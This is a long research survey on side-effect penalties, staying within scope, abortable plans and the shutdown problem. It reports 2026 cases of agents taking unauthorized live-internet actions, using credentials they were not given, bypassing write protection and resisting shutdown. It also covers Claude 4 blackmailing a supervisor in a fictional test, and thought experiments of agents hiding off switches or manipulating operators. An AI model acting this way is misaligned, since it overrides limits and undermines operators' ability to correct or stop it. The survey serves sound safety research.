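The largest group of interruptions, in which users supply missing context, is probably the best place to look for questions Claude should have asked. Claude may have been working on a wrong guess in these cases, though the study doesn't show how often a question would have prevented it.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rises to more than 40 percent by the 750th session. Over a similar period, interruptions rise from about 5 percent of Claude's turns to 9 percent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. That works only if they can see the trouble in time. Yet among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models,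 a human was involved in some way in only 67 percent of actions in the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent in the simplest.

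## Limiting side effects and staying within scope

Operators increasingly let agents work without checking every step, so an agent has to avoid damage that nobody warned it about. Designers can't list every effect to forbid because the list would be endless, as Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump thought experiment showed. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) instead proposes penalizing every large change to the world, whether good or bad.

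### Large effects and bad effects

Arbital's *low impact* suggests that identifying large effects might be much simpler than identifying bad ones, because what counts as bad depends on everything people value, and nobody can write all of that down. An AI might be able to learn what counts as large from a manageable number of examples. A car-painting AI that avoided all large changes apart from the pink paint wouldn't release self-replicating machines, even if nobody had told it that they were dangerous. Avoiding large changes would also provide some protection if the AI gained a new ability whose dangers its designers hadn't listed.

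In the comments on *Low impact*, one participant raised the same doubt as with conservative concepts, arguing that a good general learner would not need a separate measure of impact. The reply was again that the first limited AGIs may not learn that well.

Counting how many things an action changes doesn't work as a measure of impact, because every action changes everything slightly. Even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. A penalty based on this count would be at its maximum for every action, so it wouldn't affect which one the AI picks. The system could still pass early tests, while its model of the world is crude and shows only a few connections between its actions and anything else, and then fail as the model improves.

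### The world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein compare predictions instead of counting changes. Their AI has the utility function

U = u − μ · R,

where u is its score on the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. The task score has an upper limit, so the AI can't make up for an enormous impact by doing the task better and better.

To define R, they need a world without the AI. They imagine that the signal to switch it on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call it X if the signal gets through. The designers also choose a huge number of unrelated facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the whole list of values, then

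R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not X)|, taken over all possible lists v.

The penalty is small if the AI's plans leave the predictions for these facts close to what they would be if it had stayed off. The facts needn't matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of them, in the hope that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of them.

Judging impact by the AI's predictions helps with chaotic systems. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day, and he votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by one vote. The AI couldn't have predicted this, so the breakfast counts as low impact. Arbital's entry asks whether it would then be acceptable to release a poison without knowing whom it will hurt. The impact measure would catch that case only if its designers had included a fact such as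 the total number of poisonings.

The weight μ is hard to set. Designers could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million reductions might change nothing and the next might go past the safe range. There may not be a safe range, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, and the AI could predict that.

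They therefore looked for ways to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its designers compare only worlds in which the recommended stock does best. A random choice would succeed one time in 1,000 anyway, so such a world isn't strange, and the AI can make it more likely without a penalty. In another example, two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that has to hit an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss whatever coordinate it supplies. Each can therefore supply the right coordinate without a penalty, and when both do, the laser hits.

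The laser trick can also happen by accident. If two AIs share a job and each would finish it alone if the other stopped, each can conclude that it has almost no impact on the world, even though together they may do a great deal. An AI might even build its own backup to make its own impact look small.

### The house that nobody may enter

MIRI's researchers, working from a 2015 draft by Armstrong and Levinstein, described a more basic problem in their 2016 agenda. An operator asks an AI to build her a house with as little impact as possible. If she lives there, the house will affect her career and the local economy for years, which counts as impact. The AI can therefore get a better score by building the house and keeping her out. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI earns 1 point for building the house and loses 0.6 points for impact if she moves in, but only 0.2 if she can't. It scores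 0.4 if she moves in and 0.8 if it locks her out.

The agenda suggests exempting whatever follows causally from the finished house. But this would exempt the collapse of an unsound house and wouldn't exempt spending money on materials, which the operator would accept. The AI would still have to ask her about cases like these. The problem is worse in Arbital's pink cars example. If the paint consists of self-replicating machines, everything they do after covering the cars would be exempt because it follows from the completed task.

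A subtler rule would allow any consequence shared by most ways of doing the task. If the task is to paint cars pink, the rule would allow people to notice the cars, which happens however the AI paints them, and would rule out self-replicating paint, which very few methods involve. But if most ways of shutting down a nuclear plant release more radiation than necessary, the rule would allow that too, even though the operator wants as little radiation as possible.

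### Measuring lost options

Later researchers measured impact by what the agent could still do afterward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β · d from the agent's reward at every step, where β is a weight and d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0), summed over all N possible states x.

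Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline, and reach(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent gets a set of auxiliary reward functions that it doesn't pursue but has to remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that it could still collect after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

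r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The reasoning is that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. If a factory robot breaks a machine, it becomes harder to produce anything that machine was used to make, which may include what the robot's designers really wanted. By limiting damage, the designers can therefore protect the correct goal without knowing what it is.

A row of five squares can illustrate both measures. A robot stands on square 1 and a crate on square 3. The robot can push the crate to the right, but it can't pull it back or get past it. The robot earns one point for moving the crate off square 3. One push is enough, but it could also push twice. From the start, the robot can reach nine arrangements of itself and the crate: two with the crate on square 3, three with it on square 4 and four with it on square 5. The three auxiliary goals, each worth one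 point, are for the crate to end up on square 3, on square 4 and on square 5. The table treats each plan as a single action and ignores delays.

| Plan | Task reward | Arrangements still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Auxiliary goals still achievable | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Push once | 1 | 7 | 2/9 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Push twice | 1 | 4 | 5/9 | 1 | 2/3 |

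With both weights set to 1, the robot pushes once under either measure. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the robot can restore the original arrangement, would penalize one push and two pushes equally. The weights still need to be chosen carefully, since the robot does nothing if β is above 4.5 or λ is above 3.

### Compared with what?

In that example, nothing moves unless the robot moves it. If the world also changes by itself, the choice of baseline can give the agent a reason to behave badly.

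| Baseline | Situation | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | A conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner | The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt | It collects the reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all |
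| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent is driving on a winding road | It can spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because skipping an action means a crash anyway |

Turner and colleagues introduced the baseline that skips only the latest action, which prevents the failures with the sushi and the vase. The baseline also requires predicting what happens next, because an agent that puts a vase on the belt does no visible harm until the vase reaches the end.

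Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on three small grids, one with sushi, one with a vase and one with a box that could get stuck in a corner. With the latest-action baseline, both measures performed nearly perfectly on all three. However, the setup made good results easier to get, because the researchers picked the penalty weight for each grid that scored best on a hidden measure of good behavior, which a real designer wouldn't have.

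Turner and colleagues tested their agent on five grids, where the possible side effects included bumping into a person and disabling an off switch. The agent avoided all of them with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards, but a version that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Their results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for random rewards. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

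The post that first proposed the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, offered it as "a closed-form solution to low impact" and claimed major steps against the drives to self-improvement, self-protection and resource acquisition. Tests on five small grids are thin support for those claims. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells change by fixed rules. Their agent avoided many side effects there. Turner returned to the method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), still found a formal definition "elusive". Scale is a large part of the difficulty. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, and the planning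 agents that did best had perfect models of their grids, while an agent on the open internet has no comparable model of its environment.

### What a very capable agent might do

Grid experiments also can't show how a much more capable agent would lower its penalty. *low impact* lists several possibilities:

- It might freeze things. An AI whose actions disturb the weather could set up a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer do. It could also edit its programmers' brains so that they behave as if it had done nothing.
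- It might undo the good it was supposed to do. An AI could cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same.
- It might work on its operators. If they can approve some effects in advance, the AI benefits from getting them to approve more, or from steering them toward tasks with less impact.
- It might become obsessed with tiny risks. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-point penalty costs 1,000 points on average, which could easily outweigh the task.

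All of these come from an agent that pushes its penalty as low as it can, which is why MIRI also wanted mild optimization.

Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure. The AI could sort the effects of its plan by size and show the largest ones to the operator, who would decide which were good. The measure would only have to ensure that the list included every large effect.

### The incidents of 2026

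Some current AI agents have gone well beyond their assignments. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, but the activity had started on 25 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm.

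eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access allowed and some safety controls turned off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* adds that neither model was on sale in that configuration and that AISI urged "caution and nuance". The 8 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

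In September, AISI reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra from before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the agents completed an unauthorized attack on a simulated software supply chain in the following share of runs:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
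| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody outside the simulation was at risk, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. But misunderstanding the scope can't explain all of the result. Some instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, and Astra still attacked unlisted targets. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it considered it harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

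On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives a failure rate, so it isn't clear how far short the model fell. Digital Trends reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that Jain said it was difficult to have an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. Designers face a similar trade-off when they set μ, because too much restraint produces an AI that does nothing.

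### Overreach in ordinary work

Cybersecurity tests may bring out unusual behavior because they require agents to attack things. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used harmless programming requests instead and counted cases in which an agent did something outside the request, such as deleting unrelated files or changing settings the user hadn't mentioned. Claude Code never overreached when the request stated what it was authorized to do. When the researchers removed only that statement, it overreached in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios. That estimate is fairly rough, since the reported p-value would fit 13 cases out of 76, but removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every base model they compared.

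Qu and colleagues conclude that agents react to the wording of the statement and don't work out the limits of a job for themselves. Benchmark results may therefore look reassuring only because the benchmarks spell out the scope. The finding is partly good news for operators, because a sentence or two about scope seems to help a lot.

The software around a model also matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes about 7,500 runs of the same benchmark. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let agents proceed fairly freely, had substantially higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) then built scenarios that adapt to each agent and ran 10,000 tests. In one example, a user asks only to move an old database to a new format, and all four agents open stored credentials they didn't need.

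Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make the tests more natural. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user from there. A judge found the continuations about as realistic as the originals. The simulated user then steered the agent into one of three situations:

- The user asks only "how" and "why" questions, and the agent may start changing things anyway. Kimi K3 did this about twice as often as the next model.
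- The system rejects the agent's credentials, and a colleague's are within reach. The three models used them in 1 to 6 percent of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often.
- A file that the agent has to edit turns out to be write-protected. GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around the protection.

Across all 900 audits, the average severity was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten received the lowest score. The situation mattered more than the model, with rates of particular behaviors ranging from 1 to 94 percent. Every audit presented the agent with a temptation, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. The write-protected file is also debatable, because the user did want the agent to edit it. Lim and Neo removed that doubt by adding an explicit prohibition to the project's instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra then stopped completely, but Kimi K3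 continued.

### Impact penalties or permission rules

An impact penalty would discourage some of this behavior. Deleting a company's database and its backups removes many options, so relative reachability and attainable utility preservation should both penalize it heavily. But they would barely penalize an agent for using a colleague's credentials, because the code ends up in the same place whichever credentials the agent uses, and the change to the world is nearly the same size. The agent's fault is using them without permission. A penalty would also discourage large changes that the operator did authorize, such as deleting a database she no longer needs.

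Permission rules deal with authorization directly and already work fairly well in ordinary coding. Stating the scope reduced Claude Code's overreach to zero, and an explicit prohibition stopped two of Lim and Neo's three models. The exceptions are serious, though, because written rules depend on the agent obeying them, and Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra both continued after clear instructions.

Software can enforce a rule on a disobedient agent as long as the software has no gaps. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Blocking everything that isn't on an approved list would close the gaps, but it would also produce more requests for permission,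 and operators who see too many stop reading them.

A rough measure of impact could help decide which requests deserve a person's attention. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode already combines the two approaches to some extent, since it assesses both damage and scope. For today's agents, permission rules are the better protection, and an estimate of impact is a useful addition. But a system that could get around any software limit would need to avoid large side effects of its own accord, and success in simple simulated worlds is weak evidence that an impact measure could achieve that.

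## Stopping, aborting and leaving nothing running

A system can stay within its permitted scope throughout a job and still do damage afterward if something it started keeps going. Arbital describes the Disney cartoon in which Mickey tries to destroy the broom, but the broom repairs itself and makes helpers that go on pouring water.

### Three ways for a job to end

A job ends when the system judges it done, when the operator aborts it, or when a deadline passes. The table shows what else has to end in each case, using the example of a job to paint cars pink.

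| What the system may leave behind | It judges the job done | The operator aborts | The deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper programs, such as one that looks for unpainted cars | They end before the system does | They end at once | They end by their own clocks |
| Other agents doing part of the work | They learn that the job is over | They stop, and stop any agents they have started | Their deadlines are no later than the main one |
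| Machines already built | They go into storage or come apart | They stop safely wherever they are | They have no power or paint left |
| Commitments, such as paint orders and borrowed cars | The system fulfills or cancels them | The operator gets a list, because someone has to deal with them | They expire or pass to a named person |

Stopping when the task is done is the easiest case, because the system chooses when to stop and can treat clean-up as part of the task. A maximizer never reaches this point, since it can always make success slightly more certain. The clean-up also needs a goal that can be completed, because a system that had to be certain it had left no helpers running would keep looking for them forever.

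Giving a task a deadline may not make an agent stop when the deadline passes. Mickey's order concerned only how full the cauldron was at 1 pm, so the broom gains nothing by switching off its helpers then, and switching them off earlier might slightly lower its chance of success. Arbital points out that the order doesn't even forbid the broom from destroying the world after 1 pm. Mickey would have to limit when the broom and its helpers may act, as well as which results count. A proposed shutdown timer would give an agent a time-limited utility function so that it prefers to shut down after a set period. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) think this would help, but warn that there may be no period both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

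### Abortable plans

An abort is harder to prepare for because it can come at any moment, when machines may be half-built and cars half-painted. An abortable plan is one that can become low-impact whenever an abort comes, so aborting it has to stop the self-replicating paint machines as well as the AI. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes that the AI design the machines from the start so that a single instruction makes all of them, including the copies, quietly self-destruct. The AI should have to do very little during an abort.

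The condition can be written in symbols. Let π be the plan, T the time it takes, and α_t the abort procedure that is ready at time t. If R measures impact and ε is the most impact the operator will accept, then

R(π until time t, then α_t) ≤ ε for every t from 0 to T.

The words "for every t" rule out a plan that is harmless when complete but dangerous halfway through, such as one that lets the machines multiply and adds their off switch only at the end.

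Self-replicating machines make it very hard to leave nothing running. If their number doubles every hour, one machine becomes about a million in 20 hours. If an abort signal then reaches 99.9 percent of them, about 1,000 keep running, and ten hours later there are about a million again. A safer design would have each machine stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue.

Yudkowsky defines abortable plans but gives no method for finding them. His definition also relies on an impact measure, and nobody has yet made one work outside simple simulated worlds. A strict measure could make aborting a large project. For example, an AI painting cars might respond to an abort command by repainting every finished car its old color, when the operator only wanted it to stop.

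### Why an unfinished task is a reason to avoid shutdown

An abort procedure is useless if the system prevents the operator from starting it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) describes this problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes that paper's definition of a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

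An agent with an unfinished task has a reason to violate the first condition. If p is the chance of a shutdown, its expected utility is

p · u_off + (1 − p) · u_on,

where u_off is what it expects if someone shuts it down and u_on what it expects if it keeps running. When u_on is larger, lowering p always helps.

Suppose the broom has a 0.97 chance of filling the cauldron if it keeps running and a 0.1 chance if Mickey switches it off halfway. Mickey could try to offset this difference by adding a reward for shutdown. The table gives the broom's expected utility with no reward, with a reward that makes shutdown exactly as good as continuing, and with a slightly larger reward.

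| What the broom does | Chance of shutdown | Shutdown worth 0.1 | Shutdown worth 0.97 | Shutdown worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the button | 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.97 | 0.970 |
| Leaves the button alone | 0.2 | 0.796 | 0.97 | 0.976 |
| Presses the button | 1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1 |

Without a reward, the broom does best by hiding the shutdown button. Satisficing doesn't help here, because a broom with a threshold of 0.95 can accept hiding the button but not leaving it alone. This reason to hide the button disappears only when the cauldron is full, because a shutdown then no longer threatens the result.

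With the larger reward, the broom presses the button itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves something similar for an idealized agent, which avoids death if its rewards are positive numbers and seeks it if they are negative. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Thornley and colleagues are less confident that such an agent is safe, because it might misbehave on purpose so that people shut it down, or do serious harm to make sure nobody can turn it on again.

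The middle column represents utility indifference, a proposal that keeps adjusting the agent's utility so that shutting down is always exactly as good as continuing. Thornley and colleagues, citing *Corrigibility*, object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible. It therefore has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working.

Thorstad thinks this kind of analysis ignores the information in a shutdown request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares what people want should take an urgent request as a sign that continuing may be disastrous. He concludes that arguments for catastrophic risk need further assumptions about how little agents will care about human wishes. That seems right, but his reply is less reassuring for a task-limited system. Its designers chose a narrow goal to avoid having to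 specify everything people care about, so the car painter may care only about cars and not about what people want.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, wants to make agents neutral about shutdown without the exact balance that utility indifference requires. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), a trajectory is roughly one possible "life" of an agent, ending when it shuts down. The agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

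- It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" refers only to behavior here. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

This is different from rating two options equally. Thornley imagines someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No set of utilities fits these choices, because pistachio's utility would have to equal two different numbers. If the broom rated shutting down and continuing exactly equally, a slight improvement to either would make it prefer that one. A POST agent would still have no preference between a shorter and a longer life, however much the longer one improved.

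Some philosophers argue that such incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable, since a series of trades could leave it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might notice this and complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it.

Training an agent to satisfy POST requires an unusual reward, which Thornley and colleagues call DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same small maze many times without remembering its earlier runs. The maze contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

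r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The power of λ penalizes repeating the same length. With λ = 0.9, two possible lengths and 32 runs, an agent that always collects the best coins for its chosen length earns about 15.9 in total if it always chooses the same length, but about 32.7 on average if it picks each length with equal probability. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but the agent can't remember which length it chose last. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible within each.

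Thornley argues that a deployed agent that satisfies POST wouldn't flip a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown, because real actions rarely fix the time of shutdown and only change its probability. He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes the agent "neutral", meaning that it never sacrifices anything to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. For example, in a test question from later experiments, an AI drafting a speech for a mayor can divert some of its effort to making a late shutdown more likely, but a neutral agent would keep working on the speech.

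| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the chances | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score changes the chances, while a neutral agent leaves them alone because it compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8.

Neutrality has gaps, so an operator would still need abortable plans. It only stops an agent from giving up something it values to delay shutdown, and the agent might still delay it when that takes no sacrifice. Neutrality also allows any action that improves the work whenever the shutdown comes, even if the action obstructs the operator. For example, the broom could put a water barrel in front of the button because that makes pouring faster. Among lives of equal length, a POST agent that wants paperclips would prefer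 one that leaves a paperclip machine running after its shutdown. Thornley sets aside the other parts of corrigibility, including how an agent behaves when it creates new agents.

### Tests of the training method

Thornley and colleagues first trained very simple agents in nine small mazes. The agents learned to collect coins well and to vary the length of their runs, without needing many more runs than ordinary training. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 mazes with designs not used in training. They also fine-tuned language models. The table uses figures from a later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which added two models with 8 billion parameters.

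| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Neutrality is the entropy −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of each run length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and a split of about 79 to 21 scores 0.75. Usefulness is roughly the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. The agents trained with DReST unexpectedly did better than ordinary ones in new mazes, possibly because random choices kept them from memorizing the training mazes.

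The researchers trained the language models on multiple-choice questions about tasks that could take a shorter or longer time, then tested them on 500 questions in a different form, like the one about the mayor's speech. DReST lowered the average probability of paying to delay shutdown from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. Delaying shutdown had been each model's most likely answer to more than half the questions, but after training it was the most likely answer to less than 1 percent.

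These results are encouraging but limited. If Qwen picked its answers at random according to its probabilities, it would still give something up to delay shutdown in about three cases out of ten. In an earlier version with a smaller Llama model, where the model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, the rate fell only from 91 to 47 percent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also still tended not to change the chances when doing so would have improved its work at every length, so it seems to have learned something cruder than neutrality. All the tests were questions about imaginary shutdowns, which are quite different from tests of an agent at work.

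### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press the button and collect 100 in a long one. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The neutral agent still scores a perfect 1 for usefulness because it collects everything available in each run. If the long run offered a million coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time.

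Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the everyday sense too, but the 2026 experiments don't test this. Thorstad's objection is less serious for a task-limited system than for a sovereign, since the operator can decide how long the job should take and doesn't want the system to extend its own time. The objection still applies when a job needs more time than she expected.

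### Shutdown experiments on commercial models

In May 2025, the newsletter Import AI reported that Palisade Research had found some OpenAI models avoiding shutdown by default. Palisade later tested 13 models from several companies. According to Thorstad, each model had to solve a series of math problems and was told partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

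OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's instructions also told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when the instructions said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and 2 percent when they said shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

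The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied a similar setup in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each situation.

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
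| Shutdown order only after the task is complete | 100% |

The 7 percent isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. The exact wording of the instructions also matters, since Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than DeepMind's even in DeepMind's own setup.

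Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to finish the job under ambiguous instructions, and that the experiment was too confounded to be good evidence of a drive to survive. Whenever Gemini failed to comply with an instruction to allow a shutdown, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 percent of those cases, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

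A reader disagreed in the comments. He thought the models had recognized that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, and that a clear enough instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. He argued that developers can't write such an instruction for every unwanted behavior, and he expected training on longer jobs to strengthen the reasoning. One of the investigators replied that a narrow motive to finish this particular task is enough to explain the results, without a general drive that persists whatever the instructions. The reader thought the narrow motive was dangerous enough, because a model can rediscover it in every new job. They traced much of their disagreement to whether people will be able to set a capable system's goals and limits in plain language. The investigator was fairly optimistic that they will.

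The narrow motive, the one in the broom example, doesn't require a wish to survive. The results fit that example well, since all three of DeepMind's models complied once they had finished. But Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single low-stakes task, especially when most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model out of 13.

Another reader cited experiments by Anthropic in which models seemed to resist shutdown without having a specific goal. In the best-known case, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. If models behave this way with no task to finish, giving them tasks they can finish won't be enough to make them accept shutdown.

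## Behaviorist designs that do not model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a system that can become an expert on physical objects and technology, but whose designers keep it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The limit applies to humans, other AIs and, to some extent, the system itself. Claude 4's threat worked only because the model knew how an affair could harm a supervisor. An AI that knew nothing about marriage couldn't have made that threat, even if it were an expert on technology.

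A behaviorist car painter might represent people as objects that move at up to ten meters per second and must never touch wet paint. It could then steer around a pedestrian but couldn't talk her out of pressing the abort button. The name presumably refers to behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied what people do without speculating about what they think. Earlier versions of the entry called these designs "Butlerian", after a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

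A behaviorist genie would still need most of the other safety measures, including corrigibility. According to Arbital, the design is appealing because behaviorism is one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build and still leave it able to do something important.

### Five aims

Arbital lists five aims, which partly overlap:

1. No suffering by simulated people. Bostrom's word "mindcrime" means moral harm that an AI does through its own internal operation. As Arbital explains, the best model of a person may itself be a person. An AI that tests 1,000 very detailed guesses about its operator might create 1,000 conscious beings and then delete them.
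2. No modeling of distant superintelligences or alien civilizations.
3. No manipulation of programmers. An AI can't work out which explanation will win a programmer's approval if it has no detailed model of her.
4. No sentient internal processes. Parts of the AI's own program might be able to suffer even if they don't represent anybody.
5. Harder self-improvement. An AI that is bad at modeling minds, including its own, will have more trouble designing a better one.

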